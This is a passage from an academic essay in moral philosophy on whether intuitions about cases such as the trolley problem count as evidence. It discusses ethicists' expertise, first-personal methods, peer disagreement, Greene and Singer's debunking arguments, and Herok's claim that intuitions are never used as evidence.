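Kauppinen grants that nobody gets uncontroversial feedback on whether an act is permissible, but he thinks training helps in other ways. People may misunderstand a case, for instance by failing to notice that the man in Footbridge has not consented to being used, or they may react to an irrelevant detail, such as whether turning the trolley is against the law. Philosophers spend years learning to avoid both errors. Even people who grasp all the relevant facts can misclassify an act, but here philosophers can at least draw on finer distinctions. A layperson and an ethicist may both feel uneasy about Switch because the workman on the side track has a right not to be killed. The ethicist knows that infringing a right can be permissible, so she may realise that her unease does not make turning the trolley wrong. She still needs judgement, however, to decide whether infringing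 the workman's right is permissible in Switch.

Kauppinen thinks philosophers show this skill only when they consider a case in its theoretical context. Thomson's readers read Switch as a test of a principle about killing and letting die. They had in mind the everyday cases that make the principle tempting, so they could see what depended on their answer. A person who reads the same story in a survey usually cannot see this, even if she is an ethicist. Kauppinen therefore thinks we can learn little about how well ethicists judge in their own work from experiments in which the order of cases swayed their answers.

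Philosophers also revise and discount their verdicts. McMahan once judged that a pedestrian may kill a careful driver in self-defence if the driver is about to hit the pedestrian in a freak accident. The verdict suited his own theory, but he gave it little weight because most people's intuitions about the case are weak or doubtful. Colleagues screen verdicts further. If a philosopher thinks it worse to push the man off the bridge than to drop him through a trapdoor, her colleagues will ask why the difference matters and test her answer on other cases. If she opposes turning the trolley only because she read Footbridge first, she will find that most of them disagree with her. Philosophers also defer somewhat to specialists such as Thomson and Frances Kamm.

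Criticism of this kind is much better at catching one person's slips than a mistake that most of the profession shares, and Kauppinen admits that prestige and a lack of diversity can affect which verdicts survive. Deference is also risky, since a philosopher who deferred to Thomson about Switch in 1985 would have had to reverse position in 2008, when Thomson changed her mind.

Knowing the theoretical context can also bias judgement. Kauppinen reports Rini's remark that the conditions in which philosophers are best placed to judge a case are often those in which their existing commitments are most likely to bias them. Baderin preferred lay respondents for this reason. It is also unclear how anyone could measure whether the gain in understanding outweighs the bias. Kauppinen doubts that there is any test for expertise with cases except one's own judgement of other people's judgements, and such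 a test will not reassure someone who is sceptical of ethicists' judgement.

In her paper on testing expertise, Rini separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Philosophers might have better intuitions than other people, or they might have equally unreliable intuitions but use them better, by discarding the doubtful ones and comparing the rest carefully. Much of what Kauppinen describes is the second kind of skill. But if philosophers' skill lies in how they use intuitions, they could apply it to the public's intuitions instead of their own.

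### Making the costs of theories plain

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, defines a strong moral expert as someone who knows the correct moral theory and can work out what follows from it, and a weak one as someone who knows the theories that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. He claims only weak expertise for moral philosophers and would have them leave the final weighing to the public. Moral philosophers disagree too much for anyone to identify the strong experts reliably, and many philosophers doubt that people should adopt moral beliefs on someone else's word. Licon (2012), in *Sceptical Thoughts on Philosophical Expertise*, similarly says that philosophers are often experts on one another's positions, but not on which position is true.

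Weak experts can still help someone decide what to believe. A person may care about pleasure and suffering without noticing what this implies about eating meat. A philosopher can explain the implication and set out what rival theories imply. The person then uses her own values and considered judgements to weigh each theory together with its consequences. In Baderin's proposal, by contrast, the public supplies judgements and a philosopher weighs them.

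Mintz-Woo prefers this arrangement for two reasons. First, when philosophers do the weighing, they can drop public views they find confused or implausible, although as weak experts they have no special authority to do so. Second, people cannot judge a theory fairly until they know the problems with the alternatives. Someone might reject a theory because of one repugnant implication without realising that all its main rivals share it.

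One worry is that philosophers' values may differ from the public's. Mintz-Woo accepts that they probably do, but argues that working out a theory's consequences doesn't make it more attractive to people who reject its values, since they can treat an unwelcome consequence as a further reason to reject the theory. This seems right about any single argument. But philosophers also choose which theories to develop and which implications to publicise, and a reader who hears only about one theory's unwelcome implications will get a distorted picture. Mintz-Woo says a philosopher may argue for her own position when she expects others to answer her, but should set out a range of positions when few others are likely to speak.

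## The view that each thinker must work from her own judgement

Mintz-Woo would have philosophers explain what each theory implies and let other people weigh those implications. Some philosophers think each person must also supply the verdicts about cases. They hold that moral inquiry is first-personal, meaning that a thinker works from her own judgements and reasons, and reports of other people's judgements cannot replace them. They need to answer the parity argument, on which anyone who treats her own intuitions as evidence should presumably treat other people's the same way.

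### Kamm's method

In *Frances Kamm*, Voorhoeve (2009) interviewed the moral philosopher about how she works. She starts by imagining a case in detail, with an open mind, until she has something like a visual experience of it. In Loop, for example, she wants to know exactly where the side track goes before she thinks about numbers or principles. After a while she reaches a verdict and asks why she reached it, and her "inner eye" settles on one factor that seems to be responsible. She varies the case to test whether that factor explains her verdict, and looks for a principle that fits. Finally, she asks whether the principle expresses anything of moral importance.

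In one of Kamm's examples, an organ can save either a doctor, who would go on to save five other people, or a janitor, who would not. She judged that the doctor should not get priority. This seemed to support the principle that we should not treat people merely as means, as she thinks we would if we turned the janitor away for being less useful. She then imagined having several organs to give out. One could save either A or B, who are nearby, and the rest could save five people across a river that she is too weak to cross. After a transplant, B would be strong enough to take the organs across, but A would not. Kamm thought she could permissibly choose B, although A would then lose out for being less useful. She concluded that usefulness may count when it helps to distribute the resource she is handing out. The doctor's usefulness does not help with this, because the people the doctor would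 save need something else.

Voorhoeve suggested that these verdicts might come from habit. In ordinary life, people who distribute a resource are responsible only for using that resource well, partly because they seldom know what the recipients will go on to do. Kamm replied that she still saw a difference between the cases when she imagined the doctor going straight from his treatment to operate on five people whom only he could save. Anyone who suspects that habit shaped her first judgement will suspect that it shaped this one too.

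Kamm takes the final step seriously. She once proposed, roughly, that a greater good may itself cause a lesser harm, but the means we use to produce that good may not. The principle fits the usual verdicts on Switch and Footbridge, but she wanted to know why the distinction should matter, since one person dies either way. Her tentative answer was that a person has worth as an end in himself. His fate may have to be weighed against the good of other people, who have the same worth, but it should not be weighed against events that are valuable only as a means. She later wondered what this amounted to. The philosopher Baruch Brody told her that he was more confident of the verdicts than of any deeper theory, and asked why she kept looking for one. Kamm thinks that having a response to a case does not by itself show that there is good reason to act on it. She accepts that we might decide to give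 up our verdicts once we discover what drives them.

In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), Kamm explains why she prefers to work alone. She thinks "much more is accomplished" when one person considers her own judgements and tries to analyse and justify their grounds than when researchers do "mere surveys" (quoted in Norcross 2008, *Off Her Trolley?*). But a philosopher could also analyse the verdicts that surveys collect from the public, as Baderin proposes. Kamm can look inward for the factor behind her own verdict, whereas she could only guess at the factor behind a stranger's. Researchers can find that factor by changing one feature of a case at a time and seeing when people's answers change.

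### Can one person's judgement stand for everyone's?

In 1951 Rawls wanted the verdicts of many competent judges. Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice*, he wrote that for the purposes of the book the views of the reader and the author were "the only ones that count". He would use other people's opinions "only to clear our own heads".

Rawls supposed that everyone has within them "the whole form of a moral conception". A linguist who could describe one speaker's sense of grammar would know a great deal about the structure of language, and Rawls thought that a philosopher who could describe one educated person's sense of justice would likewise have a good start on a theory of justice. He assumed that people in reflective equilibrium would hold roughly the same principles, or divide along a few traditional lines, so he set other people's views aside for the time being. He did not claim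 that they were irrelevant in principle, and he thought that if people's conceptions of justice turned out to differ, it would be very important to know how.

Kamm has similarly suggested that if everyone has the same deep moral structure, one person's judgements would be enough, because everyone else would respond in the same way. Brand-Ballard quotes this remark in *Intricate Ethics*, a review of her book. In support, Kamm mentioned the psychologist Marc Hauser, who had found that people in different cultures distinguish between Switch and Footbridge.

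But Kamm told Voorhoeve that Hauser's findings had at first alarmed her, as had a developmental psychologist's report that young children respond in the same way. She thought, "I am just reporting some ingrained response!" One of Hauser's colleagues thought the agreement was great news and asked what more she could need. Kamm answered that everyone could be wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people in general make certain mistakes about probability, and these are still mistakes even though everyone makes them.

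The comparison shows that agreement is not proof, but it could still be evidence. We know that the answers about probability are mistakes because we can calculate the right ones, and nobody can calculate the right answer to Footbridge. If the common verdict on Footbridge comes from an inherited reflex, it may not be evidence at all, but then Kamm's own verdict, which presumably comes from the same reflex, would not be evidence either. Her worry is therefore a reason to put more weight on the last step of her method, where she asks whether a principle matters.

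Agreement is also much harder to find in Kamm's more complicated cases. Norcross tried many of them on students, colleagues, friends and family. For several judgements, including some that seem crucial to her argument, he found nobody who agreed with her. Brand-Ballard gives an example of how fine her distinctions can be. Kamm thinks that someone may drive five dying people to hospital even though the vibrations will topple rocks at the roadside and kill a bystander, but not if the road is made of loosely packed rocks that the car will dislodge, killing a bystander. Hauser's experiments tested only more basic distinctions. In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) lists the complaints that critics lack many of her intuitions and that, like the astronomers who followed Ptolemy, she keeps adding epicycles.

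Norcross is a consequentialist and his polling was informal. Kamm's defenders could also say that his friends thought about the cases less carefully than she did. Perhaps his friends would agree with her if they thought more carefully, but that is a prediction about other people. If Kamm may study only herself because everyone shares the same moral structure, someone needs to check that they do, which requires other people's verdicts.

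A thinker working alone also has trouble finding out whether her verdict is an accident. Norcross worries that someone's firm intuition about a case might have been quite different if she had considered another case first. A lone thinker can come to the cases fresh in only one order, but a researcher can show them to different people in different orders.

### A premise about the case

Harman (2010), in *Is it Reasonable to “Rely on Intuitions” in Ethics?*, defends arguments from cases without assuming that everyone agrees about them. In one of her examples, taken from Thomson's work on abortion, a man wakes up in hospital to find that a famous violinist is using his kidneys and will die unless they stay connected for nine months. Thomson's premise is that the man may disconnect himself. She does not also need to assume that everyone agrees, so a survey that found widespread disagreement would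 not contradict her argument. Harman thinks that the phrase "relying on intuitions" obscures this point, because a philosopher can rely on an intuitive claim without relying on the claim that it is intuitive.

Philosophers often start from premises that many people reject, such as utilitarianism. Someone who rejects a premise can still learn what follows from it. For example, a reader might agree with Peter Singer that if we have a duty to save a drowning child, we also have a duty to give to distant strangers. If she feels sure that we have no duty to give, she might conclude that we need not save the child.

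Harman also denies that people who judge a case as soon as they hear it must be relying on the mere fact that something seems true to them. When people first hear about the surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient, they often judge at once that he acts wrongly. Harman thinks that they already believed this implicitly, or that their other beliefs committed them to it.

This gives the first-personal thinker a reply to the parity argument. She can say that her evidence against pushing the man off the bridge is what pushing would do to him, not her intuition about it. If so, she is not favouring her own intuition over anyone else's. But other people's verdicts may still bear on whether she has understood that evidence. Similarly, a chemist's premise is about a compound, not about chemists, but she should still worry if half her colleagues repeat her experiment and get a different result.

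### When equals disagree

Harman takes this worry seriously. She imagines Anne, who believes that the bystander in Footbridge may not push the man. Anne learns that many people disagree, including some who have thought about the case for a long time. She would expect these people to judge such cases about as well as she does, and she thinks they have the same evidence. Philosophers call such people her epistemic peers.

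Adam Elga argues that it would be unreasonable for Anne to go on believing as before. Like Sidgwick, he thinks she would need an independent reason to trust her own judgement over her peers'. Suppose Anne and one peer each judge 80% of wrong acts and 80% of permissible acts correctly. Anne's verdict that pushing is wrong then has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Her peer's verdict that it is permissible has a ratio of 20 ÷ 80, or ¼. If their mistakes are independent, the two verdicts cancel out (4 × ¼ = 1), so someone who began with even odds should still have even odds after hearing both.

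Harman objects to treating Anne's verdict as her evidence, and sides with a view that Thomas Kelly defended in 2005. On this view, if Anne's belief was justified before she heard about the disagreement, she still has that justification afterwards, and it also justifies her in concluding that those who would push are mistaken. If her belief was already unjustified, the disagreement did not make it so. Harman also mentions a milder view, which Kelly defended later, on which Anne may keep her belief but should hold it less confidently.

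The milder view seems better. If two equally careful bookkeepers add up the same column of figures and get different totals, and one of them is right, the figures support her answer. But it would be strange for her to stay as confident as before, because she knows that a bookkeeper who had made a mistake would feel just as sure. People who think the bystander may push can also follow Harman's advice, and neither they nor Anne can tell that they are justified just from feeling justified.

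Anne could reply that people who would push a man off a bridge are not her peers. But unless she has independent grounds for saying so, such as evidence that they misunderstood the case or judge badly elsewhere, she is assuming that she is right. She can only rethink the case and talk to the people who disagree with her, whereas the bookkeepers can add up the column again.

In *Scepticism about Intuition*, Lenman (2015) makes such conversation central. He describes the pursuit of reflective equilibrium as "an interpersonal, not an intrapersonal enterprise", because he thinks it is our most rational way of trying to resolve disagreements. Each participant looks for moral beliefs she shares with her opponent and argues from them. She must still decide for herself whether an argument is good, but she will face objections she might not have thought of alone.

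### What people would say after reflection

Much of the debate about first-personal methods concerns concepts, such as knowledge or intentional action, rather than right and wrong. Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, points out that every thought experiment has an experimenter, who describes a case, and a subject, who responds to it. In a survey these are different people, so the experimenter cannot be sure the subject understood the case as she meant it. This problem mostly disappears when the same person is both experimenter and subject.

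Researchers told people about an executive whose new sales programme reduced sales in New Jersey but increased them in Massachusetts and overall. Most respondents said that the executive reduced the New Jersey sales intentionally. Ludwig notes that the story leaves out how the programme worked. Some respondents may have assumed that it moved sales staff from New Jersey to Massachusetts, in which case losing sales in New Jersey was arguably part of the plan. Two philosophers discussing the story could notice the gap and fix it quickly, while a researcher would need to run another survey.

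Ludwig also thinks that a majority can be wrong about what follows from concepts they all share. He guesses that most people in a New York park would say that the series 0, 1, 2, 3, … has more members than the series 1, 3, 5, 7, …. In fact they have equally many, because we can pair each number *n* in the first with 2*n* + 1 in the second and leave nothing over. No mathematician would change her mind because of a poll, and nobody could tell that the crowd was mistaken without working out the answer. Ludwig still finds surveys useful, because they can alert philosophers to unexpected reactions and may correct those who have let a favourite theory guide their responses.

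Kauppinen (2007) says in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy* that when philosophers write "we would say", they mean that competent speakers would say it if they considered the case carefully, in good conditions, and were guided only by what the words mean. They are not predicting how people will fill in a questionnaire. People answering one may, for instance, avoid saying something true because it would be misleading, and such answers do not reveal what the words mean. He calls answers that meet these conditions robust intuitions, and argues that surveys collect only surface intuitions.

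Kauppinen discusses a study in which Shaun Nichols told students about a psychopath who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but does not care. Nearly 85% said that the psychopath really understands that it is wrong. This seems to refute the theory that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Kauppinen would keep talking to the students. He might ask whether a friend has really become convinced that eating meat is wrong if she has no inclination to stop. Students who say no would have to reconcile this with their first answer, perhaps by deciding that the psychopath "understands" only in some weaker sense. Kauppinen admits that the questioner might lead them towards the answer he wants. He also thinks that philosophers can often reflect alone, because they have spent years using the words and being corrected by other speakers.

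This defence of solitary reflection does not work well for moral verdicts. Years of correction can teach someone what "wrong" means, but two people who know what it means can still disagree about Footbridge. Ryberg's point that ethicists have no equivalent of a proof weakens Ludwig's comparison with mathematics. The distinction between first answers and answers that survive discussion does apply to ethics, where it gives us reason to distrust quick surveys but also supports citizens' panels.

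### Taking someone's word for it

Ludwig gives a further reason for each thinker to return to her own judgement. A student may know from her teacher that the Pythagorean theorem is true and has a proof, but not yet understand why it is true. Mathematicians want that understanding, and Ludwig thinks philosophers want the same in their own subject, so each philosopher must eventually stop relying on other people's responses and see for herself.

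But in this example the student does know the theorem. If people can learn moral truths in the same way, other people's judgements can be evidence. Alison Hills describes a woman who has always enjoyed eating meat and begins to wonder whether it is wrong. She asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is, and she believes it. Hills thinks that even if the woman now knows that eating meat is wrong, she lacks moral understanding, because she cannot explain why it is wrong or apply the reasons to similar cases. Sarah McGrath asks why taking someone's word on a purely moral question seems odd. The oddness is a puzzle for moral realists, because we rely on other people for most of what we know, and if some people know moral facts better than others, relying on them should seem just as sensible.

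Hills's distinction supports a modest version of the first-personal view, since no survey result can give a person moral understanding. But people also want to avoid false beliefs, and someone else's word may be enough for that. A mathematician who hears from a reliable colleague that her conjecture is false has good reason to stop trying to prove it, even before she sees the counterexample. A philosopher who learns that nearly all thoughtful people reject what her theory implies may have reason to doubt the theory, though she will still want to know what is wrong with it.

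### Experience and narrative

Some first-personal methods make little use of stipulated cases. Chappell, in *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, thinks "science-envy" leads moral philosophers to treat verdicts as data and look for a theory that fits them. She points out that much of science does not work this way. Some scientists monitor carbon dioxide, for example, and others invent vaccines. She wants philosophers to recognise more kinds of evidence, including epiphanies, in which a value strikes someone as forcefully as beauty might, and stories, especially those people tell about their own lives.

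Thomas Hurka, commenting on her article, asked how being struck by a value differs from having an intuition. The main difference he could see favoured intuitions, because many philosophers who appeal to them admit that an apparent insight may be a rationalisation or something the thinker has picked up from her community. Talk of being "presented with" a value suggests that one cannot be mistaken. This is a fair worry, because overwhelming experiences can also convert people to cruel causes, and the force of the experience does not show whether the conversion is good.

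Chappell's appeal to stories gives other people a large role. On slavery in the American South, she thinks that what enslaved people said should, other things being equal, override the claims of owners who said that slavery did no real harm. She allows for exceptions, such as people whom slavery had left too broken to speak about it. She argues that transgender people should have similar priority in debates about them. The number of witnesses doesn't matter much in either case, since a few people who lived through slavery knew more about it than any number who did not.

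A survey reports what percentage of people think an act is wrong, but usually not their reasons. Someone who had been enslaved could describe what her owners did to her and what it was like, which would give her readers more to judge from and let them see for themselves why it was wrong. Such testimony would add much less to a stipulated case, where the description already fixes the facts. Stories can also conflict. Another commenter asked what we should do after hearing competing claims of harm, as in debates about whether trans women should compete in women's sports, and suspected that we would then need general moral principles.

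## The view that intuitions about cases should not decide between theories

After Kamm reaches a verdict on a case, she introspects to find the feature that produced it. People may not be able to do this reliably. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), the psychologist Joshua Greene describes an experiment in which people chose among several pairs of pantyhose laid out in a row. They explained their choices by the knit, sheerness or elasticity, but the pairs were identical, and people tended to prefer the ones on the right. If people also cannot identify what causes their verdicts about trolley cases, it may not matter much whether we collect those verdicts from ethicists, the public or ourselves.

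Philosophers who distrust arguments from cases make three different claims. Greene and Peter Singer claim that we have reason to distrust some of our verdicts about cases because of what causes them. Huemer claims that when verdicts conflict with certain abstract principles, we should often keep the principles. Herman Cappelen, Max Deutsch and Tomasz Herok claim that philosophers do not use intuitions as evidence. Herok's claim could be true even if intuitions were excellent evidence, and Greene's does not imply that abstract principles are more trustworthy than verdicts about cases.

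### Greene's experiment and Singer's argument

In 2001, Greene and four colleagues published a study that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure activity in different parts of people's brains as they judged such cases. Respondents read a series of dilemmas and judged whether a harmful act was "appropriate". Some acts were "personal", such as pushing the man in Footbridge, and others were "impersonal", such as hitting a switch to divert a trolley. Greene suspected that people condemn the push because the thought of it upsets them, and that without such a reaction they fall back on the obvious principle of minimising harm.

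Singer (2005) reports in *Ethics and Intuitions* that the results confirmed both of Greene's predictions. Personal dilemmas produced more activity than impersonal ones in brain areas associated with emotion. The minority who approved of personal harms that saved more lives also took longer to answer than those who condemned them, as one would expect if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction. Singer called the findings preliminary, and the timing result has not held up well. Other researchers reanalysed the response times in 2009 and found that the difference came mainly from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harmful act.

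Greene explains the results with a dual-process hypothesis, in which two kinds of mental process compete to determine a person's verdict. Fast emotional processes lead to the verdicts typical of deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Slower processes, the kind we use for abstract reasoning, lead to verdicts that are easy to justify by an act's consequences.

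Singer combines this with work by Haidt, who asked people about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, using two kinds of contraception, and who enjoy it and come to no harm. Most people quickly said it was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception, and many ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Singer's debunking argument, which he owes partly to Greene, goes roughly as follows.

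1. People judge Switch and Footbridge differently because the thought of pushing a man to his death arouses strong emotion and the thought of throwing a switch does not.
2. Our emotions work this way because our ancestors lived in small groups, where people could attack one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Nobody could kill by diverting a trolley until the last century or two.
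3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills at close range or from a distance, or whether our ancestors could have killed in the same way.
4. If people's verdicts on two cases differ because of something that makes no moral difference, their verdicts give us no reason to think that the cases differ morally.
5. So the usual verdicts on Switch and Footbridge give us no reason to reject a theory that treats the two cases alike.

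Loop fits the first premise. The bystander does not touch the man, and Singer reports that most people think it is permissible for her to turn the trolley.

Singer goes further than step 5. He thinks there is very probably no morally relevant difference between the cases, and that the bystander should push, because one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He regards this last judgement as something like a rational insight, since natural selection has not given us a general love of strangers. Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, likewise argues that a better understanding of moral psychology supports certain forms of consequentialism.

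Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, explains why debunking alone cannot take Singer this far. In 1986 somebody shot the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme in a Stockholm street. His widow picked Christer Pettersson out of a line-up, and a court convicted him. The appeal court acquitted him, because she had learnt beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic, and the other men in the line-up were police officers. She might well have picked Pettersson whether or not he was the killer, so the likelihood ratio of her testimony was close to 1. But the flaws in the line-up were not evidence that he was innocent. Similarly, if people would recoil from pushing the man whether or not it was wrong, their verdict is not evidence that it is wrong, but this does not show that it is permissible, so Singer needs a separate argument for minimising deaths.

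### What the brain scans contribute

Roskies (2018) notes that all sides agree neuroscience alone cannot establish an ethical conclusion. Greene himself thinks the crucial claim is premise 3, that our emotions are responding to something morally irrelevant, and he considers it self-evident.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, turns this into an objection. He thinks we can't discredit the usual verdict on Footbridge just by showing that emotion or evolution produced it. Emotions can help people judge well, and Tersman points out that we may need empathy to see which interests are at stake. Evolution also gave us our eyesight, which we trust. Huemer thinks moral intuitions are more vulnerable to this challenge than eyesight, because seeing predators accurately helped our ancestors survive, while having accurate values did not necessarily help. A better argument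 against the verdict is that it responds to something morally irrelevant. But this argument depends on a moral intuition about what is relevant, and Berker thinks the brain scans then add nothing to the argument.

Berker seems right about the scans. Someone can be sure that pushing a man is no worse than killing him with a switch without knowing which parts of the brain are active. But premise 1 is still an empirical claim. Footbridge differs from Switch in more than the push, and a philosopher who thinks the only morally relevant difference is that the man is used as a means will want to know which difference changes people's verdicts. Surveys that vary one feature at a time can show this, so debunking arguments can survive Berker's objection if they rest on surveys rather than scans. They still set one moral intuition against another, because someone who thinks physical force matters morally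 will reject premise 3 and regard the emotional reaction as correct.

Berker also notes that Greene's published studies did not test Switch, because respondents had to imagine driving the trolley. Many philosophers distinguish the driver from the bystander. Thomson, for example, still thought the driver may turn the trolley after she changed her mind about Switch.

Singer criticizes reflective equilibrium as well as the trolley verdicts. He sees little point in building a theory to fit judgements that we make because of how our ancestors lived or, in the case of abortion and euthanasia, because Christianity dominated our society for nearly 2,000 years. He thinks a moral theory could reject all our ordinary judgements and still be better than its rivals. Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that it lets us discard any judgement we have reason to distrust. Singer does not object to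 a version this permissive, but calls it close to vacuous because the judgements can change so much that they hardly constrain the theory.

Tersman thinks the permissive version has plenty of content. The method already excludes judgements with a distorting source, and if Greene has discovered another such source, the thinker can exclude those judgements too. The rest of the method is a theory of justification, which a utilitarian can accept as easily as anyone else. As Tersman understands it, the theory implies that no moral belief is justified independently of its fit with the thinker's other beliefs, and that she needs general principles to justify her moral views. Many philosophers reject at least one of these claims, so the theory is not empty. But it will not settle the dispute about Footbridge, because whether a thinker discards the verdict or premise 3 will depend on which she is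 surer of.

### Unger's pairs of cases

In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger tries to undermine verdicts about cases by comparing them. As Singer explains in *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, Unger describes many invented cases, reports how most people, especially his students, responded to them, and shows that the responses are very hard to reconcile. He then looks for what explains the difference.

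One pair of cases compares Singer's child drowning in a pond with a starving child abroad whom a charity could save. Most people condemn someone who ignores the drowning child but not someone who ignores the starving child. Unger argues that this is because the drowning child's suffering is more conspicuous, yet most people also think that conspicuousness doesn't affect whether we must help. Someone who has already given away most of her income must still pull the child out of the pond, so Unger concludes that if the two cases are alike, she must also keep giving.

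Unger traces other verdicts to rules he finds silly. For example, when people will die as a result, we find it harder to justify moving a person into an object than moving the object into the person, and harder to justify changing an object's speed than changing its direction. Such rules would fit the usual trolley verdicts, since the bystander changes the trolley's direction in Switch but moves a man into its path in Footbridge. Singer calls Unger's explanations devastating for the view that we should test theories against our responses to cases.

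A clash between verdicts does not settle which one to give up. Huemer sets out three claims that are hard to combine if Unger's explanation is right: that it is seriously wrong to leave the child in the pond, that it is not seriously wrong to ignore the charity, and that conspicuousness is morally irrelevant. Singer and Unger reject the second, but they then have to accept that keeping most of one's money is morally comparable to murder. A sceptic could say that this is no easier to believe than the alternatives, and suspend judgement about all three.

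### Huemer's case for abstract principles

Huemer would rather screen intuitions for signs of bias. He would distrust those that favour the person who has them, those that only one culture shares, and those that would have helped our ancestors reproduce. We can do this without first knowing which intuitions are true, because evidence about an intuition's origin can remove our reason to rely on it without showing that it is false. He thinks most of traditional sexual morality fails this screening.

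Everyday moral rules and verdicts on particular cases are the most exposed to bias, because they often concern matters, such as incest or the care of infants, on which people have strong feelings and societies have definite customs. Fewer people have strong feelings about the principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire that thing. But abstract principles have a different weakness, because people tend to test a generalisation only against typical examples. It seems true, for instance, that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. Huemer gives a counterexample in which two assassins fire at the same man. One bullet reaches him first and kills him, but without it the other would have killed him.

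Huemer therefore puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without themselves implying that anything is good or bad. One example is that if one outcome is better than a second, it is also better than anything worse than the second. Another is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. He uses this against the deontological idea that there is a way of harming a person that is wrong even when it brings someone else a slightly greater benefit. Suppose that each of two acts would harm one person in this way and benefit another:

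| | Effect on the first person | Effect on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| First act | −1 | +2 |
| Second act | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

According to the deontologist, each act is wrong. The formal principle then implies that doing both is wrong, even though it would make each person better off.

One reply is that the formal principle is false as it stands. A surgeon acts wrongly if she operates without an anaesthetic, or if she anaesthetises a patient for no reason, but she may anaesthetise a patient and then operate. Huemer gives a more careful version, on which doing both A and B is wrong if A is wrong and B is wrong given that one does A. The surgeon is not a counterexample to this version, because operating is not wrong once the patient is unconscious. But the deontologist can similarly say that once she has done the first act in the table, the second is no longer wrong,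 because it will leave both people better off than if she had done nothing. Huemer accepts that such a reply may be possible and leaves the question open. The surgeon example also suggests that even a formal principle can seem obvious because we have thought only of typical cases, and that a judgement about a case can expose the mistake.

Formal principles alone cannot tell us what to do, as Huemer accepts. A utilitarian also needs a substantive principle, such as Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. Tersman shows how easily someone could debunk this principle. Early Christians taught that love should extend beyond family, tribe and even fellow believers. This teaching probably helped their religion spread through the mixed cities of the Roman Empire, and Christianity went on to shape the culture in which Sidgwick lived. Singer distrusts common views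 about euthanasia because of their Christian origins, so he cannot easily make an exception for Sidgwick's principle.

Tersman concludes that this sort of debunking leads to scepticism about moral claims in general. A utilitarian could answer that the history explains how belief in impartiality spread, but doesn't rule out that people also saw good reasons for it. That is a fair answer, but defenders of the usual verdict on Footbridge can give it too. Huemer's screening is a reason to discount particular verdicts, such as those on harmless incest, but it doesn't show that principles are generally more trustworthy than verdicts about cases.

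### Do philosophers use intuitions as evidence?

Cappelen, Deutsch and Herok think that both sides of this dispute misdescribe what philosophers do. In *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, Herok (2023) points out that "relying on an intuition" is ambiguous. It can mean relying on a claim that happens to be intuitive, and Herok agrees that many philosophers do this. It can also mean offering a claim's intuitiveness as a reason to believe it, and Herok thinks that ethicists never do this in their published arguments. Harman drew a similar distinction to defend arguments from cases, while Herok uses it to describe them. Deutsch holds that philosophers argue for their verdicts on cases. Cappelen thinks that philosophers' talk of intuitions borders on gibberish. Herok finds this claim unpersuasive, and her argument does not depend on it.

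One of the examples in Herok's thesis, *Biting the bullet* (2023), is John Taurek's paper *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagines that he has a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Many people think it's obvious that he should save the five.

Taurek first supposes that the one person, David, is somebody he knows and likes. Some readers will agree that he may then give David the drug. But liking David could not override a real obligation to save five lives, so Taurek concludes that there is no such obligation. For readers who disagree, he supposes that David owns the drug. David may keep it, since he values his own life more than the lives of strangers, and Taurek argues that if David may save himself, any other owner of the drug may save him too. This reasoning rests on the idea that things are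 bad only if they are bad for someone. Each death is bad for the person who dies, but there is nobody for whom the sum of five deaths is bad. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance. He therefore rejects the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, which Singer regarded as a rational insight.

Herok observes that Taurek admits his opponents' view seems obvious to many people, but never explains why this should count for so little. His critics do not appeal to this intuition either. Derek Parfit replied that David's permission to save himself may not extend to anybody else. Kamm and T. M. Scanlon objected that tossing a coin makes the size of the larger group irrelevant, which seems to deny that each of its members matters. Jens Timmermann proposed a lottery that gives each of the six people an equal chance, so that someone from the group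 of five would win five times out of six. If intuitions were standard evidence in ethics, we would expect someone to object that Taurek's conclusion is counterintuitive and therefore probably false.

Gregory Kavka came close to doing so. He argued that, on Taurek's view, it would be no worse to waste some of the drug and save fewer than five people than to save all five, and remarked that none of us was likely to find this acceptable. Herok answers that Kavka was probably appealing to common ground, a premise he expected readers to accept already, for whatever reason. But if readers accept the premise only because it strikes them as true, whether the argument convinces them still depends on their intuitions.

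Thomson's deference to other people about the nail file also fits Herok's account badly. Herok thinks she accepted their verdict because the property rights at stake are trivial. It seems more natural to say that she provisionally accepted the verdict and then looked for what would explain it.

Herok allows that intuitions can guide a philosopher's research, as a hunch can lead a detective to fingerprints. The detective then shows the court only the fingerprints. But a philosopher's reasons, unlike fingerprints, are usually further moral claims, such as Taurek's claim that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone. At some point the philosopher has no further reason to give, and it is then hard to say what supports her last premise except that it seems true.

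If Herok is right, a survey that found widespread disagreement about the drug case would not damage Taurek's argument or his critics' replies, because neither he nor they offered other people's agreement as a reason. The parity argument also would not apply to philosophers who do not treat their own intuitions as evidence. Herok concludes that such surveys are largely pointless, and Cappelen thinks they do harm, because they encourage philosophers to care about unreflective answers. But a description of how philosophers usually argue cannot show that the public's judgements are not evidence, since perhaps philosophers should have been using them. Herok sees no reason to give spontaneous judgements extra weight, but that claim needs a separate argument.

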